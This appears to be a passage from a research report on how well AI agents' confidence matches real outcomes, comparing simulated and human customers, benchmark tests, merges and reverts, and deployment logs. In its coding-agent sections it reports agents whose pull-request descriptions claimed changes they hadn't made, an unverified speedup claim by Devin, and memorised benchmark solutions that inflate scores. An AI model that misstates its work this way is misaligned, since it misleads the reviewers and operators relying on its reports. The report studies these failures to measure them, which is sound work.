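An average over all customers can also hide a calibration gap for some of them. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and divided each group by age. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. The last column of the table shows the calibration gap of an agent whose average confidence was 0.50, the same as its success rate with simulated customers.

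| Participants | Success rate | Error against simulation (points) | Gap at average confidence 0.50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | −0.6 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | −2.1 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 | +10.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 | +16.6 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | +3.8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | +6.5 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | +6.3 |

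On average, such an agent would be almost perfectly calibrated for SAE speakers and overconfident by about 11 points for AAVE speakers. The difference in success between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 participants, so its figures are the least certain.

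The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers. This is consistent with the agent misunderstanding AAVE speakers, but dialect and race coincided in the two groups, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between participants.

Giving the simulated customer an identity didn't reliably reduce the error. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points, and the one for Nigeria changed little. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another study that found simulated customers show smaller differences between groups than real customers do. Calibration within groups would protect the airline when its mix of customers changes, but it requires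 graded conversations with people from each group, and an airline rarely knows which dialect a customer speaks.

### A larger study with a newer agent

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people did each task, for 495 conversations. The team compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

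The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8%. It was lower than with people when the customer was one of four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

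Simulated customers may have been easier because of how they wrote and how they responded to mistakes. With GPT-4o as the customer, 1% of messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. About 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, a participant typed a name and postcode without writing a full sentence and took eight turns to finish, while the simulated customer wrote full sentences and took three. In an airline task where the agent had found the wrong reservation, the participant repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated customer apologised and moved on to another request.

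The team also calculated an ECE-style error, grouping tasks by the agent's average success over all 31 simulators. This measures difficulty better than five runs do, so regression to the mean should be much weaker. The same error between separate groups of people was 0.081. Chance alone would produce an error of about that size between two sets of 165 conversations, so a perfect simulator would reach the same level.

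The median ECE over the 31 simulators was 0.123, about 0.04 above this level. Three simulators were within 0.01 of this level, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst at 0.339. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users can't exceed the ECE, so for half of the simulators it was at most about 12 percentage points.

A low error doesn't show that a simulator behaves like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error, 0.081, but only three of the 31 models scored lower on the team's overall index of resemblance to people. As a simulated user, it may have made some tasks easier and others harder, with the effects cancelling out within each difficulty level.

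### Where the studies agree and differ

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail, chosen evenly across difficulty levels | 165 retail and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Source of difficulty levels | Five runs with one simulator | Average over 31 simulators |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% on the same tasks | Up to 77.8% |
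| Error with GPT-4o as customer | 0.151 | 0.096 |

Both teams found that simulated customers are too polite, that the agent's success depends on which model plays the customer, and that rewriting the simulator's prompt helps in some ways and hurts in others. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, but its error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on 50 tasks.

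The two success rates with people aren't comparable, because the smaller study deliberately included many hard tasks. That is also part of why the errors with GPT-4o as the customer differ, along with the noisier difficulty levels that come from using five runs. GPT-5.2 is a much newer agent than GPT-4o, so the finding that simulation overstates success is not limited to old models. No one has run both agents with people on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap is shrinking as agents improve.

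Both studies also paid participants to play a part. A participant who overlooks half of the instruction causes a failure, but a real customer who drops a request has changed their mind, so role-playing may make people look harder to help than real customers are. But Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part well. Careless participants often cause failures, so this screening, which an airline can't apply to its customers, probably raised the success rate.

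### Using simulated customers to set a threshold

Suppose the airline fits a calibrator on conversations with the most favourable simulator, where the agent succeeds 77.8% of the time, so its average confidence is 0.778. If that average stayed the same with people, the agent would be overconfident by 0.14. For an uncalibrated agent, this gap could add to an existing one, since Rabanser and colleagues found their agents severely overconfident on τ-bench with simulated customers.

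If this were pure label shift, correcting for it would halve the odds of success. A confidence of 0.80 would become 0.67, and the airline would have to raise its threshold from 0.80 to about 0.89.

But that correction assumes that failed conversations are alike in simulation and with people, and they seem to differ. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each setting, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. A calibrator fitted on simulated customers would have learned mostly from the agent's own mistakes, such as a wrong calculation. It would have had fewer examples of customers misreading a question or confirming the wrong item, and might give those conversations high confidence.

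The agent's confidence could adapt without recalibration, since a customer's confusion often shows in the conversation. For example, a model that asked for the order number three times might become less confident. Neither study tested this, although it would have required asking the agent only one more question after each conversation.

### When people and the grading rule disagree

A calibrator learns to predict success as its grader defines it. Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the agent had completed the task. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's rule as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Conversations that passed were therefore no more likely to satisfy the customer than those that failed.

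By the participants' judgments, about 68% of conversations succeeded. The rule rejected 38% of those successes and accepted 66% of the failures. On Fiedler's scale of grader quality, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the rule scores about −0.04. A calibrator fitted on the rule's verdicts could be perfectly calibrated to the rule and still give the airline no information about whether customers thought their problem was solved.

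The participants' judgments can also be wrong. The chat window showed them traces of the agent's tool calls, but a participant who didn't read these closely could miss a change to the wrong record. Participants could also mark a task as incomplete because company policy didn't allow it, and 81% of these conversations passed the rule, since the agent had been right to refuse. The rule accepts only one final database state, so it can reject other valid solutions. Customer ratings in deployment logs have weaknesses similar to those of the participants' judgments.

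Simulated customers are poor substitutes for participants in judging an agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than participants did and was more willing to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), simulated users called a package "perfect" although it contained none of the image files they had requested.

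### Customers with their own money and cards

Researchers set the role-players' goals, so neither study could observe a customer who loses interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of 374 conversations, Chen gave a language model the real conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another model labelled the customer's attitude to buying in the real and simulated messages.

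| Customer's eventual decision | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not buy | 25.1% | 13.5% | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Bought | 16.0% | 13.6% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated customer asked the price where the real one wrote "Busy". The table also shows that simulation can remove signals a calibrator needs. Real customers who didn't buy were more likely to show resistance than those who did, so resistance predicts a lower chance of a sale. In the simulated messages, resistance was equally common in both groups, so a calibrator fitted on them would give it no weight.

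Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This made it resist more with buyers and non-buyers alike. The problem would have seemed solved to a team that checked only the average, but the difference in the simulator's errors between the two groups barely changed.

The study has a single author and covers sales in one culture. A language model assigned the labels, though labels from a second model showed the same pattern. Someone who needs a refund has more reason to stay in a conversation than someone being sold a service. But some airline customers will also give up, whereas τ-bench's simulated customers are told to continue until they reach their goal.

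*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customer conversations at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. The bank had deployed four versions of its card-delivery agent over time. For each version, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator whose maker co-wrote the paper. A language model graded both sets on the same five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data.

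Snowglobe identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. This is weak evidence, since a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last.

The largest difference was for the second version, whose average failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. Simulation made this version look worse than it was, whereas most simulators on τ-bench made agents look better. A confidence calibrated to the simulated scores would have been about 0.12 too low for real customers. Longer simulated conversations may be one reason, because they gave the agent more chances to make a mistake. Over half had at least six customer messages, compared with 24% of the real ones.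 The simulator also spreads its conversations over planned types of request and customer, and the bank may see a different mix.

The direction of the error therefore depends on the simulator, so an airline can't safely correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from its agent's confidence. Nubank used simulation to select candidate agents and then tested them on customers. In one customer test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points with a new agent. The simulator invented the results of tools that change records, so the simulated tests couldn't expose a faulty back-end system.

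Nubank's study comes closest of these to a direct test of calibration, because it graded the same agent versions in the same way with simulated and real customers. But the paper reports no confidence scores for the agents, so it can't show whether agents that were well calibrated in simulation stayed so with real customers.

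## Coding agents in test suites and in real repositories

The airline's developers might also use an agent to fix bugs in the booking software and let its changes go live without review when its confidence is high. Coding agents have been far too confident on benchmarks to justify this. Their calibration in real codebases is harder to judge because success there means that developers accept and keep a change, whereas on a benchmark it means that the change passes a fixed set of tests.

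### Confidence before, during and after a run

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked three models to predict their own success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, and a solution counts as a success if it passes hidden tests. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

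A second agent built on the same model made the predictions. It could read the code but not the test results. Before the first agent's run, it had only the task and the codebase. During the run, it also had the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. After the run, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. In a variant of this review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

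Each cell in the table shows the average confidence, followed by the ECE.

| Point of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeed) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, 0.35 | 99%, 0.77 | 64%, 0.38 |
| After 25% of steps | 67%, 0.32 | 87%, 0.65 | 58%, 0.31 |
| After 50% of steps | 63%, 0.32 | 80%, 0.58 | 37%, 0.19 |
| After 75% of steps | 47%, 0.19 | 67%, 0.54 | 17%, 0.21 |
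| Ordinary review | 73%, 0.42 | 77%, 0.66 | 61%, 0.37 |
| Bug-finding review | 61%, 0.30 | 62%, 0.53 | 47%, 0.24 |

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the bug-finding review was the best calibrated method. It beat the ordinary review and the estimate before the run for all three models, but some of the estimates during the run had a lower ECE. Those estimates are less useful than their ECE suggests. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17% during the run, so it was bound to look well calibrated when it passed the true success rate of 27%. The drop was also slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

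Looking for bugs sometimes uncovered a real fault. In one task, a search on the OpenLibrary website had to return an extra identifier. The ordinary review gave a small, plausible patch 85% confidence. The bug-finding review found that later code would still drop the identifier and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail.

For GPT, though, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on good patches (0.11) and bad ones (0.12). Recalibration could achieve that effect more easily. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to past outcomes, cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01. An ECE that low on 100 tasks probably means the adjusted confidence scores were nearly identical. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad patches. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64, though chance could explain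 both increases.

For the airline, the models' weak ability to rank patches by their chance of success is a larger obstacle than their overconfidence. Before and after the run, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.64 for every model and prompt. The ordinary review of the finished patch ranked slightly worse than the estimate made before the run. A constant forecast equal to each model's success rate would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-finding review scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Recalibration could remove the overconfidence, but it would leave the airline with almost no changes it could safely release without review.

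### Faulty tests

Some of this apparent overconfidence could come from tests that reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

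In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

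The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the auditors chose tasks that a model often failed. It represents about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Suppose an agent solves 80% of all tasks and the tests reject every correct solution to those 82. Its measured success rate would be 67%, and it would look overconfident by 13 percentage points even if it were perfectly calibrated. The same problem would also affect Cao's audit of early forecasts, which took its outcomes from the same tests.

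Memorised solutions, by contrast, raise the score. All three models that OpenAI tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. If it solved all 31 from memory, they added about 6 points to its score. Confidence calibrated to that score would be too high on the airline's private code.

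OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an automated process that flags tasks likely to be faulty by examining attempted solutions, task data and failure records. It also reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed 80.3% of tasks with the same 73% average confidence as GPT's ordinary review would be slightly underconfident, so the results of Kaddour and colleagues are a poor guide to newer models.

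But faulty tests are unlikely to explain those results. The tests would have had to reject 52% of GPT's correct solutions, while accepting no wrong ones, for its 73% confidence to be right on average. The rejection rate would have had to be 56% for Claude and 71% for Gemini.

### Whether maintainers would accept the change

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a change will be accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

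The share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the average difference to 24.2 percentage points. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

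Which figure matters for calibration depends on what the confidence is meant to predict. If the airline wants the probability that its reviewers will accept a patch as submitted, an agent calibrated to the tests would be overconfident by about 0.35 on average. The adjusted figure of 0.24, which compares the agent with accepted human work, is a fairer measure of ability.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code, or for not solving the problem. METR notes that better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. The review was also artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks.

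The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, in which engineers judged whether tests were fair, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

A rejected patch may also be close to acceptable. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, estimated that patches that passed the human-written tests needed 26 minutes of further work on average before a project could merge them. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours. A single success label does not distinguish such a patch from a useless one.

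### What a merge counts

Real projects produce many decisions about whether to merge code. The AIDev dataset records 930,292 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular projects. OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened these between December 2024 and July 2025.

Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than a failure by the agent. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests to find out why each was rejected. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Clear failures accounted for 24%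 of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's, while workflow reasons accounted for 45% of Devin's and 17% of Codex's.

A merged pull request doesn't always mean that the agent succeeded alone. In a sample of 364 merged pull requests, reviewers had asked for changes or added their own code in 15.4%. The share was 59% for Copilot and under 1% for Codex.

These shares, combined with the merge rate of the 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests from which the samples came, give four possible success rates. The last column shows the calibration gap for an agent with an average confidence of 0.70.

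| What counts as success | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no visible help from a reviewer | 53% | +0.17 |
| Merged | 63% | +0.07 |
| Merged, leaving out workflow closures | 71% | −0.01 |
| Merged, leaving out workflow and unexplained closures | 83% | −0.13 |

The airline should choose the definition that matches its decision. If it wants to release changes without review, it should count merges that needed a reviewer's help as failures. It should leave out duplicates closed before anyone looked at them.

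Many merges also involve little or no review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, finds that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. The person who started the agent often belongs to the project and may simply merge the result. The record doesn't show whether that developer checked the code before opening the pull request.

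Some merged changes turn out not to work as claimed when researchers rerun them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent changes meant to make software faster. In one, Devin claimed to cut a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer approved the change and the project merged it within about an hour, but nobody reported measuring the speed again.

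Of 30 merged changes that were rerun, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of 23 rejected changes that could be rerun, six delivered the claimed improvement. The samples were small, and the tests of rejected changes mostly used workloads that an agent had built. Still, a merge is an unreliable sign that this kind of change does what it should.

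### Differences between repositories

Whether a change is merged also depends heavily on the project that receives it. Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories. After adjustment for the size of the change and features of the project, the variance in rejection rates between repositories was 2.4 times as large for agents as for people.

Suppose that the average repository merges 70% of an agent's changes. By a rough conversion of Russo's estimates, a repository one standard deviation stricter would merge about 44%, and a repository one standard deviation more lenient about 88%. If the average repository also merged 70% of human changes, the corresponding range would be about 54% to 82%. An agent that reports 0.70 confidence in every repository would be calibrated in the average one, overconfident by 0.26 in the strict one and underconfident by 0.18 in the lenient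 one.

Differences between repositories can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and permissions. Some agent changes are undisclosed: a developer's account opened the pull request, and only traces in the code's history reveal the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of undisclosed agent changes, compared with 78.9% of human changes. But within the same repository, and for changes of similar size, they merged undisclosed agent changes 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones.

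The reversal happens because developers use undisclosed agents mostly in repositories that merge nearly everything. Human changes had a merge rate of 86.2% in repositories with undisclosed agent changes and 75.6% elsewhere. An invented example with two groups of repositories reproduces the effect:

| | Lenient repositories | Strict repositories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rate, human changes | 95% | 70% | 80% |
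| Merge rate, agent changes | 91% | 66% | 88.5% |
| Share of human changes | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of agent changes | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Agents are 4 points behind in both groups but 8.5 points ahead overall. This is the same task-mix problem as with the airline's seat changes and family rebookings, but here the mix is of repositories rather than types of request. An agent with a confidence of 0.885 on every change would look perfectly calibrated in the pooled data but be overconfident by more than 0.2 in the strict repositories. If the airline's own codebase is strict, the airline can learn little from a vendor's average merge rate.

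The gap within repositories stayed the same when Barrak and colleagues adjusted for the type of change, such as a new component, a fix or an upgrade. However, many closures were housekeeping. The researchers closely read ten rejected upgrades by undisclosed agents and found that automatic rules had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three.

In comparisons across all repositories, acceptance rates differ by type of task. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of about 90% for documentation and 74% for bug fixes. An agent that gave both an 80% chance of acceptance would be underconfident by about 10 percentage points on documentation and overconfident by about 6 on bug fixes.

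Gong and colleagues also scored how well each pull request's description matched its code, a signal that doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence. When the match was poor, often because the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made, projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. A calibrator could use this signal, but it would rarely matter because only 1.7% of the 23,247 pull requests had a poor match. Removing them would raise the overall acceptance rate by less than one percentage point.

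### Reverts and later maintenance

Some faults appear only after a merge. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) tracked merged changes for 90 days and counted how many were followed by a commit (a saved change to the code) that appeared to revert, or undo, earlier work.

| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
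| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | Up to 3,076 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. In this data, 83% of Codex's pull requests were merged, but its success rate falls to about 78% if merged code must also survive 90 days. Devin's falls from 54% to 46%. An agent whose confidence matched its merge rate would be overconfident by 5 to 8 points under the stricter definition.

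The revert counts are approximate because Kraishan looked for messages that mentioned a revert on the file each pull request had changed most. This misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it could count the revert of a different change to the same file. Teams also choose which agent gets which tasks, so the difference between Codex and Devin may partly reflect easier work. None of the five agents created more maintenance than people did, as measured by the number of later commits relative to the size of the change.

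A team that waits to see whether changes are reverted gets a better measure of success, but each label arrives three months late. By then the team may have replaced the agent's model, so the labels would describe a version it no longer uses.

### Devin's confidence ratings

These studies of pull requests measured outcomes but not confidence. The closest field evidence with both comes from Cognition's May 2025 announcement of Devin 2.1. As described earlier, sessions that Devin rated green were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request. Cognition doesn't give the merge rates, number of sessions or time period, and doesn't say which of a session's several ratings it used.

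The ratio implies that at most half of the red sessions ended in a merge, since the merge rate for green sessions can't exceed 100%. But the ratio doesn't determine how well the ratings rank sessions. With equal numbers of green and red sessions, merge rates of 90% and 45% would give an AUROC of 0.76, while 40% and 20% would give 0.62.

Devin's merge rate was 54% in Peralta and colleagues' data. If Cognition's sessions had the same merge rate and were split evenly between green and red, about 71% of the green sessions and 36% of the red ones would have ended in a merge. Even the green sessions' merge rate would then be below the airline's threshold of 0.8. The real figures could be quite different, since Cognition's customers may not resemble open-source projects and the calculation ignores yellow ratings.

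The ratings might also reflect the repository more than the quality of the code. If one project merged 80% of Devin's changes and another 40%, and Devin rated every session green in the first and red in the second, changes from green sessions would be twice as likely to be merged, but the rating wouldn't help anyone choose between changes within either project.

Devin's confidence ratings also affect the outcomes. A team can have Devin rate every issue in its tracker, then assign it only those with the highest confidence. When Devin is unsure of its plan, it waits for a person to approve the plan. The red (low-confidence) sessions in Cognition's data are therefore ones that somebody chose to run anyway, perhaps with extra guidance, which would make the ratings look less informative than they are. Developers may also review green (high-confidence) sessions less carefully, which would make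 the ratings look more informative than they are.

If Cognition published the number of sessions and merges for each colour in each repository, readers could see how well the ratings rank sessions. Testing calibration would also require Cognition to state what merge rate a green rating is supposed to mean, because a colour isn't a probability.

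## Measuring calibration from deployment logs

A benchmark grades every run, but in deployment most runs end without anyone recording whether they succeeded, and the few with recorded outcomes are rarely representative. The airline can still estimate its agent's calibration, but only if it logs the right data when each task runs and knows how each outcome came to be recorded.

### What to log

| Record for each task | Why it matters |
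|---|---|
| Confidence at the moment of the decision | An estimate made later, with more information, is a different forecast |
| Task type | Calibration can differ between types, and their proportions change |
| Model and scaffold version | Pooling versions mixes agents with different success rates |
| Whether a person approved, corrected or took over the work | The result no longer shows what the agent does alone |
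| Outcome, its source and its date | Sources disagree, and a success can turn into a failure later |
| The chance that someone would check the task | The airline needs it to weight the checked tasks correctly |

The date matters because failures take time to surface. Suppose the agent makes 100 refunds at confidence 0.8 and gets 20 wrong. Customers report five of the errors within a week and the other fifteen over the next two months. After a week the success rate looks like 95%, so the agent seems underconfident by 0.15, although it is perfectly calibrated. On a monthly chart, the latest month would look best. The airline should compare tasks at the same age, for example by checking each one 60 days after it ran.

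Each task also needs an identifier that connects the agent's confidence to the outcome. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, but the company couldn't reliably group requests from customers' software into sessions. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A model provider therefore can't easily measure the calibration of its customers' agents. The airline runs its own scaffold, so it can attach one identifier to every request, booking change and complaint that belongs to a task.

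### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Often well under 1% of tasks | Minutes | People with a strong opinion rate more often |
| Reopened tickets | Every closed ticket | Days to weeks | Customers who give up count as successes |
| Merges | Every proposed code change | Minutes to weeks | Reviewers' taste, project workflow and unreviewed merges |
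| Reverts | Every merged change | Up to months | Misses faulty code that someone rewrote without a recorded revert |
| Human corrections | Tasks that someone watches | Immediate | Depends on who is watching, and why they step in |
| Random expert audits | Whatever share the team pays for | Days | Small, though reviewers overlook some faults |
| Language-model judges | Every task | Minutes | Systematic errors, especially on faults that span several messages |

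People interrupt agents for many reasons, so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. New users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%, possibly because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and watch the work instead. If the airline counted every interruption as a failure, its agent would seem to get worse as employees learned to use it.

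The same study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. At most, the result shows that the agent's uncertainty rises with difficulty. Without a confidence score and an outcome for each task, we can't tell how often the agent succeeds when it proceeds without asking.

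The definition of success can affect measured calibration more than errors in measuring success do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. A stricter measure, verified success, also required evidence such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 28–33% of sessions were verified successes, while 91–92% succeeded at least partly. An agent with an average confidence of 0.7 would look overconfident by about 0.4 if only verified successes counted, and underconfident by about 0.2 if partial successes counted too.

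Verified success also depends on what users choose to say. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, and Anthropic suggests they may be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for. The transcripts don't show whether anyone later used the code.

Users who never click a rating may still complain in the conversation, and software can search for these complaints. The detector in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 69% of the feedback in one test set, with no false alarms. On a second set it found 36%, and 39% of its detections were wrong. A calibration estimate based on this detector would miss some feedback and count some false detections.

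A language-model judge may not be a substitute for user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that models revised with and without the user's feedback. The responses revised without it fixed the user's problem less often, but the judge preferred them in most settings.

### Mendral's production agent

Alba's *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right* describes how Mendral tries to grade its own agent from its logs. Mendral sells agents that investigate failures in the automatic builds and tests that run when developers change code. The company reports that its agent completed 35,305 investigations in 60 days. Mendral has no set of failures with known causes to test against, and it can't reliably rerun old cases because the code and machines have since changed.

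Users gave a thumbs up or down to 70 of these 35,305 sessions, which is 0.20%, although Alba reports 0.14%. In 94 sessions, a user told the agent it was wrong and supplied missing context. Engineers marked 81 of 9,226 reported problems as not real. The company trusts these last two signals most, but both are rare.

Merges are far more common. Customers decided on 628 of the agent's proposed fixes and merged 68.3%. By default the agent opens a fix only when its confidence is at least 0.9, so if merge rate measured accuracy, the agent would be overconfident by at least 0.2. Alba argues that it doesn't, citing a customer that had merged only one of 14 high-confidence fixes. Mendral read three of the rejected fixes and judged all three diagnoses correct. In one case the agent had proposed adding a missing setting to an existing file, and the team put the same setting in a new file instead.

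This fits the evidence from open-source projects, where many rejected changes show no clear failure by the agent. But the vendor was judging its own product, on three cases. These cases show that a rejection can follow a correct diagnosis, but not how often that happened among the roughly 200 rejections.

Alba also compares the agent's confidence with what engineers did about each reported problem. The last column is calculated from the company's counts.

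| Confidence | Problems | Resolved | Dismissed | Still open | Resolved, as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 353 | 154 | 88 | 111 | 64% |
| 70 | 712 | 372 | 150 | 190 | 71% |
| 80 | 1,554 | 798 | 382 | 374 | 68% |
| 90 | 6,230 | 2,566 | 2,594 | 1,070 | 50% |
| 100 | 36 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 94% |

If we count "resolved" diagnoses as right and "dismissed" ones as wrong, the agent is roughly calibrated at a confidence of 70 and overconfident by about 40 percentage points at 90, where most of its diagnoses fall. Alba concludes that the model is more likely to be wrong when its stated confidence is higher. The company's counts don't establish this. The table contains 3,216 dismissals, but engineers marked only 81 problems as not real over the whole period. Nearly all the dismissals must have been for another reason, such as a duplicate report or a decision not to fix the problem.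 Alba suspects that many of these diagnoses were wrong too, but gives no count.

At confidence 90, the success rate is 41% if only resolved problems count as correct, and about 99% if every problem that nobody marked as not real counts. Mendral plans to replace the agent's stated confidence with the past resolution rate at that level, which would lower a score of 90 sharply. Engineers would then see the chance that a team resolves the problem, which is useful but different from the chance that the diagnosis is right.

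The agent also re-investigates old problems when new information arrives. In one case, it had blamed failed tests on import warnings with 90% confidence. Eight days later, a second investigation found that the warnings appeared 52 times in every job, whether it passed or failed. The tests had failed because the machines running them lost contact with the server. The log has to keep every diagnosis with its original confidence, because a log of only the latest diagnosis would omit this error.

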